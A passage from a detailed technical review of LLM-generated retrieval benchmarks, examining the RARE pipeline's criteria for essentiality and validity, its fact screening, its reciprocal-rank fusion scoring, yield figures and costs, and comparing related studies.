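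An LLM judge is unlikely to detect that a question is worded unlike real queries. Filice and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the questions using QGEval's definitions, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the coronavirus papers, the plain-prompt questions scored 1.00 for fluency and 0.99 for conciseness, and DataMorgana's scored 1.00 for both. Nearly all the questions merit full scores under those definitions. A judge needs examples of real queries for comparison to detect unnatural wording.

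Natural questions can also be worse test items. DataMorgana's questions about the coronavirus papers scored 0.89 for answerability, compared with 0.98 for the plain-prompt questions. One expert-written question in COVID-QA, "What can respiratory viruses cause?", has dozens of correct answers. Benchmark builders should imitate the length and vocabulary of real questions but not their vagueness, unless they want to test how a system handles vague requests.

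### Essentiality and its origin in conciseness

RARE's essentiality criterion, the counterpart of QGEval's conciseness, is aimed at the "excessive adjectives, adverbs, and decorative expressions" that models often add. QGEval credits its definition of conciseness to a 2021 paper by Yi Cheng and colleagues on controlling the difficulty of generated questions.

The typical fault has changed since QGEval. In QGEval's pilot sample, about one in six of the faulty questions contained text copied needlessly from the passage. One question about the Pet Shop Boys begins with nearly two sentences about their song "Domino Dancing" before asking which month the album *Introspective* came out. The annotators gave it an average of 1.67 out of 3 for conciseness but full marks for clarity and answerability. The question could also fail RARE's answer exclusion criterion, because the copied text names the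 album that a system might otherwise have to find.

RARE's examples contain ornate wording instead of copied sentences. One question asks for the "exact chronological period" in which the "highly distinguished Nobel laureate Marie Curie" did her "groundbreaking research" at the "prestigious University of Paris". The approved version is "When did Marie Curie work at the University of Paris?"

Human-written questions in QGEval did much better on conciseness than on fluency, with the highest conciseness score of all 15 sources (2.998). GPT-4 scored 2.897 with examples in its prompt and 2.943 without. Two older automatic metrics that compare a question with its passage tended to give wordier questions higher scores, probably because copied text resembles the passage it came from. Their correlations with the annotators' conciseness ratings were −0.51 and −0.55, so filtering questions with either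 metric could favour padded ones.

### A deletion check

Neither RARE nor QGEval gives a procedure for deciding which words are surplus. The following check is an illustration of how a builder could do it. Let *A*(*q*) be the set of correct answers to a question *q*. A word or phrase *m* is surplus if deleting it leaves that set unchanged:

*A*(*q* without *m*) = *A*(*q*)

The builder deletes one modifier, works out the correct answers to the shorter question, and restores the modifier if the answers have changed.

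| Wording in the question | Deleted words | Effect on the correct answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the 1994 film 'The Lion King'" | "1994" | The director of the 2019 remake becomes a correct answer. | Keep |
| "highly distinguished Nobel laureate Marie Curie" | "highly distinguished" | None | Delete |
| "Nobel laureate Marie Curie" | "Nobel laureate" | None, because the name identifies her | Delete |
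| "the university where Marie Curie worked" | "where Marie Curie worked" | Any university would fit. | Keep |

The builder should delete modifiers one at a time, starting each time from the shortened question. Suppose a question asks for Amazon's long-term debt "on 31 December 2024, at the end of its 2024 financial year". Either phrase can be deleted because both give the same date, but deleting both leaves the question without a date.

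The check is limited by the builder's knowledge of the possible answers. An LLM judge given only a passage about the 1994 film could easily mark "1994" as unnecessary. The judge therefore needs to consider the whole document collection, and for general-knowledge questions it also needs information from outside the collection. Even then, the right decision can change over time. Before the remake came out, "film" was enough to distinguish the 1994 version from the stage musical. Keeping dates and place names is safer even when they seem unnecessary, since they add only a word or two.

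Some modifiers are hard to classify. If "groundbreaking" in the question about Curie's research is only praise, deleting it changes nothing, but if it refers to particular discoveries, deleting it changes the dates. RARE's approved version also replaces "research" with "work", which could cover a different period. A builder who shortens a question this way should check the reference answer again.

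Deleting words also can't make every question natural. Cho and Lee's question about the "precise geographical placement" of Amazon's headquarters is still clumsy without "precise" and needs to be reworded.

### When shorter questions become vague

Essentiality conflicts with clarity if a judge treats every modifier as unnecessary. For example, a judge that prefers shorter questions would rank "What was Amazon's long-term debt?" above the same question with a date.

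RARE's clarity check comes before the ranking but passes nearly everything, so some vague questions will reach the essentiality judge. Showing the judge the reference answer and the competing facts in the collection would help it tell a necessary date from an unnecessary adjective.

Descriptions that add a hop to a multi-hop question also have to stay. One of RARE's approved examples for fluency is a question about how much Disney paid for "the media group founded by Rupert Murdoch". Replacing the description with "21st Century Fox" would shorten the question but remove a hop.

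### Surplus words in RARE's own examples

Another of RARE's approved fluency examples is "In which city is Amazon—the e-commerce company founded by Jeff Bezos—headquartered?" The description accompanies the name instead of replacing it. By the deletion check, it should be removed, because the word "headquartered" already shows that the question is about the company and not the river.

The question may be ambiguous because Amazon has a second headquarters in Arlington, Virginia. The clause about Bezos doesn't resolve this, but the word "principal" would. It might be the only modifier worth keeping from the version that RARE rejects, which is clumsy and much worse overall.

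The example illustrates only fluency, so Cho and Lee may not have meant it as a model of essentiality. Still, their fluency criterion encourages "creative rephrasing", and a judge that follows it could reward the additions that the essentiality judge is supposed to penalise. An approved example should meet all the criteria for the finished question.

Similar padding appears in RedQA, the finished benchmark. One item opens with "As part of a strategic review of large-model deployments" and then asks how long it took to train a GPT model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, and on what hardware. The opening does not affect the answer, which is three to five months on 25,000 NVIDIA processors. It is also misleading, because the sentence can be read to mean that someone trained the model as part of the review.

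The published examples include other introductory phrases, and not all of them are surplus:

| Opening | What happens if it goes |
|---|---|
| "As part of a strategic review of large-model deployments" | The answer stays the same. |
| "For a quarterly market outlook" | The answer stays the same. |
| "In NVIDIA's compensation disclosures" | The question no longer names the company. |

Two of the eight published questions begin with an invented purpose that has no effect on the answer. Eight questions are too few to estimate how common this is among all 2,418. The ten-candidate design may contribute to this, since adding a purpose is an easy way to make one version of a question look different from another.

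Unnatural wording also gets through. The three-hop audit question that names no company begins "Identify the attestation provider", much like RARE's low-fluency example about Amazon's headquarters, which begins "Identify the precise geographical placement". Cho and Lee don't publish the rejected candidates, so readers can't tell whether the judge had a better version to choose from.

Some padding is realistic, because people often explain why they are asking. DataMorgana's premise option allows for this. In one of its examples, a user says they have an American work visa and then asks how often they can leave and re-enter the country. That premise affects the answer, unlike the strategic review. A builder who also wants irrelevant premises should add them deliberately and label them, so that their effect is measurable.

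### Effects on scores

No published study appears to have measured how purely decorative modifiers alone affect text benchmark scores. Cho and Lee don't report how RedQA scores would change without the surplus words, and research on related changes gives only indirect evidence.

The closest study is *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026), which tests questions about images. Four models added modifiers to questions with a yes-or-no or numerical answer, and other models answered both versions. Accuracy generally fell with the modifiers, by an average of 4.82% for Claude and 13.28% for Llava, an open model. The modifiers from three of the four models did not significantly change Claude's answers.

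The effect depended heavily on which model had added the modifiers. GPT's accuracy fell by more than 38% with Gemini's modifiers but rose with its own. Decoration alone is unlikely to help a model answer, so some of the modifiers may have carried useful information. Others may have described the image wrongly, so the drops can't be attributed to decoration alone.

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measures how individual adjectives affect results on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests. For each model compared, the ten most influential adjectives on each test had only one word in common. The adjectives' effects on two different models were almost uncorrelated. If decorative words in benchmark questions behave similarly, they could help some models and hurt others in ways that are hard to predict.

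Studies of length and style are less directly relevant. *KNIGHT* (2026) cites research in which models did worse on longer medical exam questions and mathematics problems, but a longer exam question usually contains more facts to consider, not just more adjectives. *Out of Style* (2025) tests how RAG systems respond to changes in a query's formality, readability, politeness and grammar, but does not test decorative modifiers.

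In a search test, surplus words in a question could worsen the search results before a model starts to answer. A keyword search for the question about training a GPT model would also look for "strategic" and "review", so it might favour passages about company strategy. A search based on meaning might be less sensitive to individual words, but the opening phrase would still affect which passages it ranked as similar.

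A benchmark builder could measure this directly with pairs of questions that differ only in words that the deletion check identifies as surplus. Running the same systems on both versions would show separately how the surplus words affect search and final answers. Because GPT responded so differently to its own modifiers than to Gemini's, the added words should come from several models.

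## Validity: excluding trivial and meta questions

A question such as "What is the title of this document?" can be clear and answerable but not worth asking, because a correct answer is no evidence that a system can find useful information.

Cho and Lee use validity to rank such questions low. Their judge applies two tests. One is whether the information is worth having, so the answer should offer more than a trivial fact. The other is whether someone would have a reason to ask, out of curiosity or practical need. They give three examples that fail:

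| What the question asks for | Why it ranks low |
|---|---|
| The number of letters in the name of the university where Marie Curie worked | The number gives no information about Curie or the university. |
| The title of the document | The title identifies the document but adds nothing about its subject. |
| The page on which a report appears | The page number describes only the layout. |

The letter-counting question is the least obvious failure because it takes two steps. A system must find that Curie worked at the University of Paris and then count letters. An approved alternative asks which element she discovered and named after her native country. The answer, polonium, also takes some working out, but the question is about her work.

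The two tests can give different results. An employee who has to cite a report has a good reason to ask for a page number, though the number doesn't matter to anyone else. A question can also combine two worthwhile facts that nobody would ask about together.

"Trivial" can also mean too easy. *RAGCap-Bench* (2025), a test for RAG agents, had several models answer each generated multiple-choice question and discarded it if they all chose the same option. This removed 70% to 85% of the questions in each dataset. Such a filter can discard easy questions that are worth asking, such as the year of Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and keep ones that aren't, such as the number of letters, on which models might well disagree. It also discards hard questions on which every model chooses the same wrong option.

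### Asking about a document and mentioning one

A meta question asks about a document's metadata, such as its title, file name or page number, rather than its subject. A question can mention the document without being a meta question.

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand computer science papers and supplies the paper with each question. One question asks what major errors the error analysis in Section 5.1 identified. The answer is that the model under study often clicked in the wrong place or scrolled in the wrong direction. The section number only tells the reader where to look. "Which section contains the error analysis?" would be a meta question.

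In RARE, the question about Section 5.1 should fail the contextual independence criterion, because a person using a search system doesn't have the paper open. A benchmark builder could fix that question by naming the paper and the model instead of the section, but no rewording would make the question about a document's title worthwhile.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the document reissued with a new title, file name and page layout. If the correct answer would change, the question is about metadata. The errors in Section 5.1 would stay the same, although the section might have a new number. Chen and colleagues had annotators check all such numbers against the final version of each paper and update them.

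A judge that rejects everything resembling metadata could discard useful questions about dates. For example, a US patent usually expires 20 years after its filing date, so that date matters to anyone who wants to use the invention. One of the legal facts that Cho and Lee publish includes the date of an executive order that set a minimum wage for federal contractors.

Other questions seem to be about the subject but have answers that mean nothing outside the document. *DR Pixel* (2026), which also builds questions from research papers, filters out questions that ask for a list of a paper's internal identifiers, such as the labels of its experimental runs. This filter removed only about 0.2% of the drafted questions, so the defect seems rare, at least after the two earlier filters.

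### Screening facts before writing questions

RARE removes most trivial material before it writes any questions. If the writing model never receives the fact "The document title is tesla_2023_annual_report.pdf", it can't write a question from it. An LLM judge passes or fails each atomic fact, looking for five error patterns:

- **Missing essentials:** the fact omits who, what, when, where or how.
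- **Fragmented information:** the fact is only part of a statement.
- **Insufficient context:** the fact makes sense only with the surrounding text.
- **Little use:** the fact is trivial or a circular definition.
- **Meta information:** the fact concerns the document's metadata, web addresses or structure.

"Discovered the theory of relativity" fails because it doesn't give the discoverer or the date. "The merger was announced" fails because it doesn't name the companies.

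| Collection | Facts extracted | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 42,825 | 55.6% |
| Patents | 39,282 | 57.5% |
| Legal | 24,815 | 58.0% |
| Wikipedia | 26,093 | 73.2% |

Cho and Lee attribute Wikipedia's higher rate to its cleaner text. Only the last two of the five error patterns concern whether a fact is worth asking about. The published rates combine all five, so they don't show how many facts were trivial and how many were incomplete.

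Screening facts is much cheaper than rejecting finished questions. Screening and ranking all 133,015 facts cost $76.95, or about 0.06 cents per fact. Writing and checking the 48,000 candidate questions cost $460.07, or about 1 cent per question, partly because the small GPT-5 Nano screens the facts while the larger GPT-5 writes the questions. A bad fact also affects all ten candidates in its group, which together cost almost 10 cents to write and check.

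Screening saves more as the number of hops grows, because one bad fact can spoil a whole group. If a builder drew four unscreened finance facts at random, the chance of all four passing would be 0.556⁴, or about 10%. RARE's writing model chooses related facts from a pool of 100, so it would probably avoid some of the bad ones, but many groups would still contain at least one.

Screening facts reduces cost, and it is also the only step in RARE that rejects material outright for being trivial. The five pass-or-fail checks on questions don't test whether a question is worth asking, and validity only affects the ranking.

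However, a model can write a trivial question from a good fact. For example, it can turn "Marie Curie worked at the University of Paris" into the question about the number of letters. The screen also passes some facts of doubtful value. One question in RedQA asks whose accounts Meta includes in its consolidated financial statements. The answer is Meta itself, the subsidiaries it controls and certain other entities of which it is the main beneficiary. US accounting rules require much the same of any company, so the answer reveals almost nothing about Meta.

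### Scoring educational significance

Educational significance is one of the five qualities that the two LLM judges score in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, on a scale from 0 to 4. The judges consider whether the knowledge is worth learning, whether the difficulty is suitable and whether the question promotes understanding. Their prompt includes an example for each score:

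| Score | What the example asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Which section of a scientific article would describe the experimental protocol? | Methods |
| 1 | What type of institution probably employs a scholar who is researching the Bangladesh Liberation War? | A research university |
| 2 | How many years separate a book published in 1980 from the sentencing of a Mughal prince in 1661? | 319 |
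| 3 | When was the statue *Amazone* finished? | 1923 |
| 4 | Which state is the historical centre of both mass car production and the recording studio of a soul singer like Anita Baker? | Michigan |

The examples for 0 and 1 are clearly poor questions, but the one for 4 is also hard to defend. Car production and soul music are both worth knowing about, but hardly anyone would ask for the state that connects them. The judges aren't instructed to check whether someone would have a reason to ask the question, which is RARE's second test.

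A judge can't recognise a worthwhile question by its form. The example for 2 uses the same arithmetic as a question that Cho and Lee approve of, about how many years passed between Apple's founding and the first iPhone. That interval is informative about the company's history, but the 319 years in the example are meaningless because the question gives no connection between the book and the prince.

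The cut-off of 8 points out of 12 can also let through questions with little educational significance. The other four qualities are worth 8 points in total, so a question that scores only 1 for educational significance can pass with 7 of those 8, and one that scores 2 needs only 6. A builder who cares about educational significance should set a separate minimum for it and write better examples.

The paper uses this filter for training data, not for a benchmark. Removing the whole filter lowered a trained model's average accuracy on six knowledge tests from 22.8% to 21.7%. This is modest evidence that filtering helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of educational significance. A few trivial questions do less harm among millions of training examples than in a benchmark with a few hundred items.

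### Excluding editorial and empty exchanges

Chen and colleagues start from questions that people had a reason to ask. Their source is OpenReview, a website that publishes reviewers' comments on research papers together with the authors' replies. Language models split the reviews into pairs of comments and replies and rewrite them as questions and answers. But a reviewer's reason for asking may disappear once the authors have revised the paper, so a model filters out three kinds of exchange:

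| Excluded exchange | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
| Temporary or editorial | The authors have corrected "benchamrks" to "benchmarks". |
| Dependent on outside material, or evasive | "See Section X" |
| A promise without substance | "We will add a limitations section" |

The first exclusion resembles RARE's rule against meta questions, since a corrected spelling gives no information about the research. The last exclusion concerns the reply more than the question. A reviewer may ask a good question about a method's limits, but if the reply only promises to discuss them later, the benchmark builder has no reference answer. RARE doesn't have this problem because it starts from facts that can serve as answers.

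After filtering, human reviewers removed another 8.87% of the items because they were low quality or the paper didn't answer them.

*IntelliAsk* (2026) also filters reviewers' questions, but does so to train a model to ask better ones. One stage removed 41,000 questions as non-technical or irrelevant. Some of the remaining questions were pure opinion or dismissed a technique without giving a reason, so *IntelliAsk* added another stage. It had earlier removed 34,000 questions with fewer than 100 characters. That cutoff may work for peer reviews, but all three questions that Cho and Lee give as examples of high validity are shorter.

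### Worthwhile questions without a single answer

One of those three examples is "What is considered Marie Curie's greatest achievement?" People have good reason to ask it, but it has no unique answer. One biographer might choose the discovery of radium and polonium, another her research on radioactivity, and a third the fact that she was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes. If the supplied text names only one of these, the question is answerable from that text, but another document in the collection may give a different answer.

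Another of the examples, "What is the theoretical maximum efficiency of a silicon single-junction solar cell?", has a milder form of the same problem. The usual answer is about 33% or about 29%, depending on which energy losses the calculation includes.

Cho and Lee are stricter about this when they rank facts in RARE. They rank the statement that Newton's *Principia* "was a profoundly important book" low for questionability because it doesn't lead to a question with a single answer. By that standard, the question about Curie's greatest achievement should also rank low.

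A question must pass RARE's answerability check before the validity judge ranks it, which limits this problem, but nearly all questions pass. If a question about Curie's greatest achievement passes, the validity judge may rank it above a question about a date, which is less interesting but has one correct answer.

Builders can avoid the conflict by requiring each question to be worth asking and to have a definite answer. Šindelář, Prášil and colleagues (2026), in *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading*, generate questions for training automatic graders of school tests. The questions must test understanding and not just recall, but they must not be subjective and must have only one or a few correct answers. A model then checks the questions against these rules. For example, a question about why an experiment failed can meet both requirements if the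 text gives the reason.

A weaker rule against subjective questions may not be enough. The judges in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* reject an answer as unverifiable only if it is completely subjective, such as "blue" for the most beautiful colour. They might accept "the discovery of radium" as Curie's greatest achievement because the discovery is a fact, even though calling it her greatest is an opinion.

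### Who decides what is worth asking

The main reason to judge whether a question is worth asking is that a benchmark usually counts every question equally. If 20 of its 100 questions ask for titles and page numbers, a system can gain up to 20 points by getting better at a task that few users need. Developers may then focus on that task.

Generated questions can differ greatly from the ones people need answered. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared 1,851 generated questions about a university faculty in Warsaw with 322 questions that students said they had recently needed answered. Questions about thesis procedures made up 6.3% of the generated set but 1.2% of the students' set. Questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5% of the students' set and none of the generated set.

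The generated questions also favoured the wrong search system. The system that did best on them found the right page among its top five results 89.6% of the time. On the students' questions this fell to 52.7%, the same as a system that took about an eighth as long. The choice of topics was not the only cause, because the generated questions were much longer, which helped the slower system's keyword search. Judging questions one at a time wouldn't have corrected the imbalance in topics, because a question about thesis procedures is reasonable on its own.

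The main argument against judging a question's worth is that it depends on the user. Some students wrote only "Session end date?" or "Timetable?" A judge looking for educational value would probably rank these low, yet the academic calendar alone was the right source for 25.3% of the student questions that a page could answer. One of RARE's finance facts is that Tesla had $2 million in certain lease receivables maturing after 2028, which an auditor might ask about even though most people never would.

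Human judges face the same difficulty. In *UniDoc-Bench*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators whether each of 1,600 generated questions was natural, meaningful and something a person would ask to find information. The annotators approved 96.25% of them. But the documents covered eight fields, including law, healthcare and construction, and an annotator's idea of a natural question may differ from a lawyer's or a builder's. As with fluency, a sample of real questions would give human and model judges a firmer basis for their judgments.

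A trivial question can also test a real ability. Peng and colleagues filtered out or rewrote questions such as "How many logos are in Apple Inc.'s 2023 report?" before the annotators saw them. They considered these questions unnatural for a RAG system but typical of visual question answering, which tests whether models understand images. Counting letters is also a reasonable test, because language models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. Chen and colleagues allow counting in questions about experimental results.

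In a search benchmark, though, counting letters makes the score harder to interpret. A system that finds the University of Paris but miscounts gets the same zero as one that finds nothing. The answer also depends on which name the system counts, since "University of Paris" has 17 letters and "Sorbonne", a common name for it, has 8. A builder who wants to test counting should put such questions in a separate set with its own score.

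## Combining the criteria into a filter

A question that reveals its answer is useless however natural it sounds, but a slightly stiff question can still test what it should. RARE treats these faults differently, removing any candidate that fails one of the five checks and using the four ranked qualities only to decide which of the remaining candidates enters the benchmark.

### Why some criteria reject and others rank

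If a builder averaged the results of the five checks instead, a question that failed answer exclusion but passed the other four would still score 80%. Cho and Lee call their stricter rule "zero tolerance".

A judge can often tell which of two questions sounds more natural, but how natural a question has to sound is a matter of taste. Ranking questions by fluency avoids having to set a threshold. Ranking works less well for validity, because a question about a document's title is useless however high it ranks.

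Rejecting every question that fails any check also removes some sound questions, because no check is perfectly accurate. If each of the five checks wrongly rejected 5% of sound questions, independently of the others, only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the sound questions would remain. Cho and Lee accept such losses, arguing that a flawed question distorts the benchmark's scores, while a lost one only has to be replaced. That is reasonable if the losses are random. But if the judge regularly misclassifies the number of a law as a reference to document structure, the benchmark will have too few questions about particular laws.

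*Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* offers some evidence that LLM judges' scores can help choose between questions. A model trained on the highest-scored questions averaged 20.6% on six knowledge tests, compared with 18.3% for one trained on questions chosen without any such control. Taking equal shares from every subject did about as well (20.9%), so picking the best questions is not the only way to improve a set.

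### How RARE combines the rankings

Each of the four qualities has its own prompt, which asks an LLM judge to score the candidates from 0 to 1. The pipeline turns the scores into ranks, ignores the scores themselves, and gives each candidate *x* the total

*s*(*x*) = 1/rank₁(*x*) + 1/rank₂(*x*) + 1/rank₃(*x*) + 1/rank₄(*x*)

The candidate with the highest total enters the benchmark. The method also ranks the atomic facts, with five terms instead of four.

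Cho and Lee use ranks because a model's scores on different criteria are not comparable. If the fluency scores all lie between 0.85 and 0.95 and the validity scores between 0.2 and 0.9, validity will dominate an average because its scores are more spread out. Ranks remove that problem, but they can put two candidates a full place apart when their scores differ by only 0.01. Ties also need a rule, since two candidates that share first place could each receive 1 point or something less.

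Here is an invented example with three candidates:

| Candidate | Connectivity | Fluency | Essentiality | Validity | *s*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.67 |

All three questions have an average rank of 2, but B clearly loses, while A and C tie under the formula. One of those two will enter the benchmark, even though A is the most padded of the three and the least worth asking, and C is the clumsiest and the most like a list.

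The example shows that a higher total doesn't necessarily indicate the "broader inter-criterion consensus" that Cho and Lee say it does, because the formula mainly rewards first places. Moving from second place to first adds 0.5 to a candidate's total, while moving from tenth to second adds only 0.4. Nauru uses the same weights to elect its parliament, and they favour candidates with devoted supporters over candidates whom most voters find acceptable.

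The original method gives first places much less weight. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, combined the results of several search systems by adding up

1/(*k* + rank)

with *k* = 60. They included the constant to limit the influence of a single system that ranks a document unusually high. RARE's formula is the same with *k* = 0. The difference matters more with ten candidates, as in this second invented example:

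| Candidate | Ranks on the four qualities | Total with *k* = 0 | Total with *k* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 8, 8, 8 | 1.375 | 0.0605 |
| E | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.333 | 0.0635 |

Without the constant, a question that ranks first on one quality and eighth of ten on the other three scores higher than a question that ranks third on all four. Adding the constant reverses their order. In the first example, B still scores lower than A and C with the constant, but only just (0.06452 against 0.06453). Whatever the constant, a question with a mix of high and low ranks scores slightly higher than one with consistent ranks and the same average.

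Cormack and colleagues tried several constants in a pilot that combined 30 versions of a search system. They measured the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top.

| *k* | 0 | 10 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.2072 | 0.2123 | 0.2145 | 0.2147 | 0.2142 | 0.2098 |

The constant's value mattered little between about 10 and 100, but zero gave the worst result of the twelve values tested. Zero also removed the method's advantage over Condorcet fusion, which orders documents by pairwise majority vote and scored 0.2074. The best constant for four rankings of at most ten questions may well be smaller than 60, but Cho and Lee report no comparison of different values.

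Reciprocal ranks may also be unsuitable for this task. Cormack and colleagues see it as a strength that one or two systems can raise a document's position substantially, since those systems may have found something relevant that the rest missed. But their systems were all meant to measure the same thing, while RARE's four rankings measure different things, so ranking first for fluency is no evidence that a question is worth asking.

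A builder who wants balanced questions could choose the candidate whose worst rank is best. This rule would select B in the first example and E in the second. The builder could also set a minimum score for each quality before ranking, which needs no further model calls because the judges already return scores. Scores for different qualities are not comparable, so the builder would have to read examples to set each minimum separately.

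### The test of the ranking method

Cho and Lee tested their method on 100 long passages from HotpotQA, averaging about 350 tokens each. Models ranked sentences from the passages, and a ranking counted as good if it placed the sentences people had marked as evidence near the top.

The main measure was NDCG@3, which is based only on the top three places in a ranking. In its usual form, an evidence sentence gets 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score from 0 to 1. If a passage has two evidence sentences and a model ranks them first and third, the score is (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.63), or 0.92.

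They compared three kinds of prompt. The holistic prompt was an instruction to rank by overall quality, with no criteria named. The joint prompt listed all five criteria for facts, and the separate prompts each covered one criterion. They also compared three ways of combining the results: averaging the scores, averaging them after rescaling each criterion's scores to run from 0 to 1, and rank fusion.

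The table gives average NDCG@3 over five runs. The percentages in brackets are the standard deviation across runs divided by the average, so a lower percentage means the results varied less.

| Prompt | Combination | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | None needed | 0.352 (5.2%) | 0.395 (2.7%) |
| Joint | Average | 0.325 (5.8%) | 0.385 (4.5%) |
| Joint | Stretched average | 0.320 (6.6%) | 0.395 (3.7%) |
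| Joint | Rank fusion | 0.419 (1.7%) | 0.454 (4.3%) |
| Separate | Average | 0.376 (4.1%) | 0.400 (3.1%) |
| Separate | Stretched average | 0.391 (3.3%) | 0.424 (0.9%) |
| Separate | Rank fusion | 0.463 (3.2%) | 0.467 (1.7%) |

RARE's combination of separate prompts and rank fusion scored highest with both models. Most of the improvement came from rank fusion. With GPT-5 Nano, switching from averaging to rank fusion raised the score for separate prompts by 0.087, while switching from a joint prompt to separate ones raised the score under rank fusion by 0.044.

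Naming the criteria was not enough to produce the gain that Cho and Lee attribute to it. Their joint prompt beat the holistic prompt by 0.419 to 0.352, but it both named the criteria and used rank fusion. When they averaged the joint prompt's scores instead, it did worse than the holistic prompt with both models.

The case for separate prompts is weaker with the larger model. GPT-5 gained only 0.013 from them under rank fusion, less than the typical variation between single runs of the joint prompt (about 0.02). Separate prompts also take five calls instead of one. RARE ranks with GPT-5 Nano, for which the gain was clearer, but a builder using a stronger judge might reasonably choose the joint prompt.

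Cho and Lee recommend the method partly for its stability. It was more stable than most of the alternatives, but not the most stable with either model. GPT-5 Nano varied least with the joint prompt and rank fusion, while GPT-5 varied least with separate prompts and stretched averages.

The larger limitation is that the test ranked sentences on the five fact criteria rather than questions on connectivity, fluency, essentiality or validity. It therefore gives no direct evidence that the method picks the best question. Cho and Lee acknowledge that they validated the method only on sentences from Wikipedia passages.

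The measure is also indirect. HotpotQA's evidence sentences support the answer to one particular question, and a passage may contain other sentences that are just as clear, specific and useful. This may be why even the best method ranked an evidence sentence first only 33% of the time. A more direct test would be to have people choose the best of several candidate questions and count how often each method picks the same one.

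### Other evidence on separate prompts

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges* gives stronger evidence that criteria affect each other when they share a prompt.

A 2026 paper compared models' verdicts when they judged each criterion separately and when they judged all the criteria at once. On a set of medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, the verdicts of Qwen3-32B, an open model, matched on 89% of individual criteria, but they matched on every criterion for only 36% of the conversations. If a filter rejects any item that fails a single criterion, one changed verdict can decide whether the item is kept.

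Random variation explains little of this, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation. The problem also occurs with short lists of criteria. On another dataset with only three criteria, scored from 1 to 5, Qwen3-32B gave fully matching scores for 41% of the items. These figures measure consistency, so they don't show that the separate verdicts were the correct ones.

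Telling a model to judge each criterion separately may not be enough to keep its judgments independent. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested models as judges of responses to prompts with images. It told them not to let one judgment influence another, but judging all the criteria in one pass still affected some models more than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion at a time for its main results, partly to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the ratings on others.

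A language model can combine the separate judgments instead of a formula. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) judges search results on four criteria, then uses a further prompt to combine the results into one label. This method scored highest in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than any other. A model could weigh a serious weakness in a way that a sum of ranks can't, but its reasons for preferring one question over another would be harder to check.

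### How many questions survive

RARE produced 2,418 questions from 4,800 groups of facts, a yield of 50.4%. According to Cho and Lee, a group counts as a success if at least one of its ten candidates passes all five checks. The yield under this rule is hard to reconcile with the pass rates of the individual checks.

If the checks were independent, the share of candidates passing all five would be the product of the five pass rates. For one-hop finance questions, that product is 0.708 × 0.744 × 0.972 × 0.990 × 0.984, or 49.9%. Each cell in the next table gives this product first, then the success rate that Cho and Lee report.

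| Collection | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 49.9% / 50.7% | 44.6% / 56.7% | 49.8% / 56.7% | 46.4% / 51.0% |
| Patents | 40.0% / 42.3% | 32.2% / 38.0% | 38.8% / 45.0% | 31.2% / 34.7% |
| Legal | 49.1% / 51.3% | 42.4% / 53.0% | 42.6% / 50.7% | 40.8% / 46.7% |
| Wikipedia | 71.1% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 58.3% | 47.5% / 53.0% | 38.3% / 46.7% |

The reported rates are only slightly higher than the products, but ten attempts per group should have raised them much further. If each candidate had an independent 50% chance of passing, all ten would fail in one group out of 1,024, and RARE would have lost about 5 of its 4,800 groups instead of 2,382. Even at the lowest product in the table, 31.2%, all ten would fail in only about 2% of groups.

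One possible explanation is that the ten candidates in a group usually pass or fail together because they depend on the same facts. But this clustering would have to be extreme. For one-hop Wikipedia questions, the failure rates of the five checks add up to 31.7%. If those rates cover all 3,000 candidates, at least 68.3% of them, or about 2,050, passed every check. Only 214 of the 300 groups produced a question, so those groups would have averaged at least 9.5 passing candidates out of ten, while all ten failed in each of the other 86. Bad facts could cause some of this, but whether a question reveals its answer also depends on its wording, which is supposed to differ between candidates.

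Alternatively, the success rate may describe one candidate per group, perhaps because the pipeline chose a candidate before applying the checks. The pattern in the table fits this explanation. A question that leaks an intermediate step often fails both answer exclusion and information equivalence, so more candidates pass every check than the product predicts. One-hop questions have no intermediate step to leak, and their reported rates are at most 2.3 points above the products, compared with 12.1 points for two-hop finance questions.

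This explanation contradicts Cho and Lee's description of the count, and only the results for individual candidates could show which is correct. If candidates pass or fail together, writing more versions of a question hardly helps other builders, and it is better to draw new facts. If the pipeline effectively tested one candidate per group, a builder who tests all ten could keep far more groups from the same material.

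The filter also changes the mix of questions. Cho and Lee started with 300 groups for each combination of collection and number of hops, but finished with 214 one-hop Wikipedia questions and 104 four-hop patent questions. One-hop questions make up 31% of the final Wikipedia set and 24% of the finance set. These questions are the easiest for search systems, so their larger share in the Wikipedia set raises its overall score relative to the finance score. Comparing scores at the same number of hops avoids this problem.

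### What the filter costs

Building the four collections cost $660.10 in charges for OpenAI's models.

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Extracting facts | $26.17 |
| Screening and ranking facts | $76.95 |
| Computing similarity between facts | $0.18 |
| Checking for repeated facts | $96.73 |
| Writing, checking and ranking questions | $460.07 |

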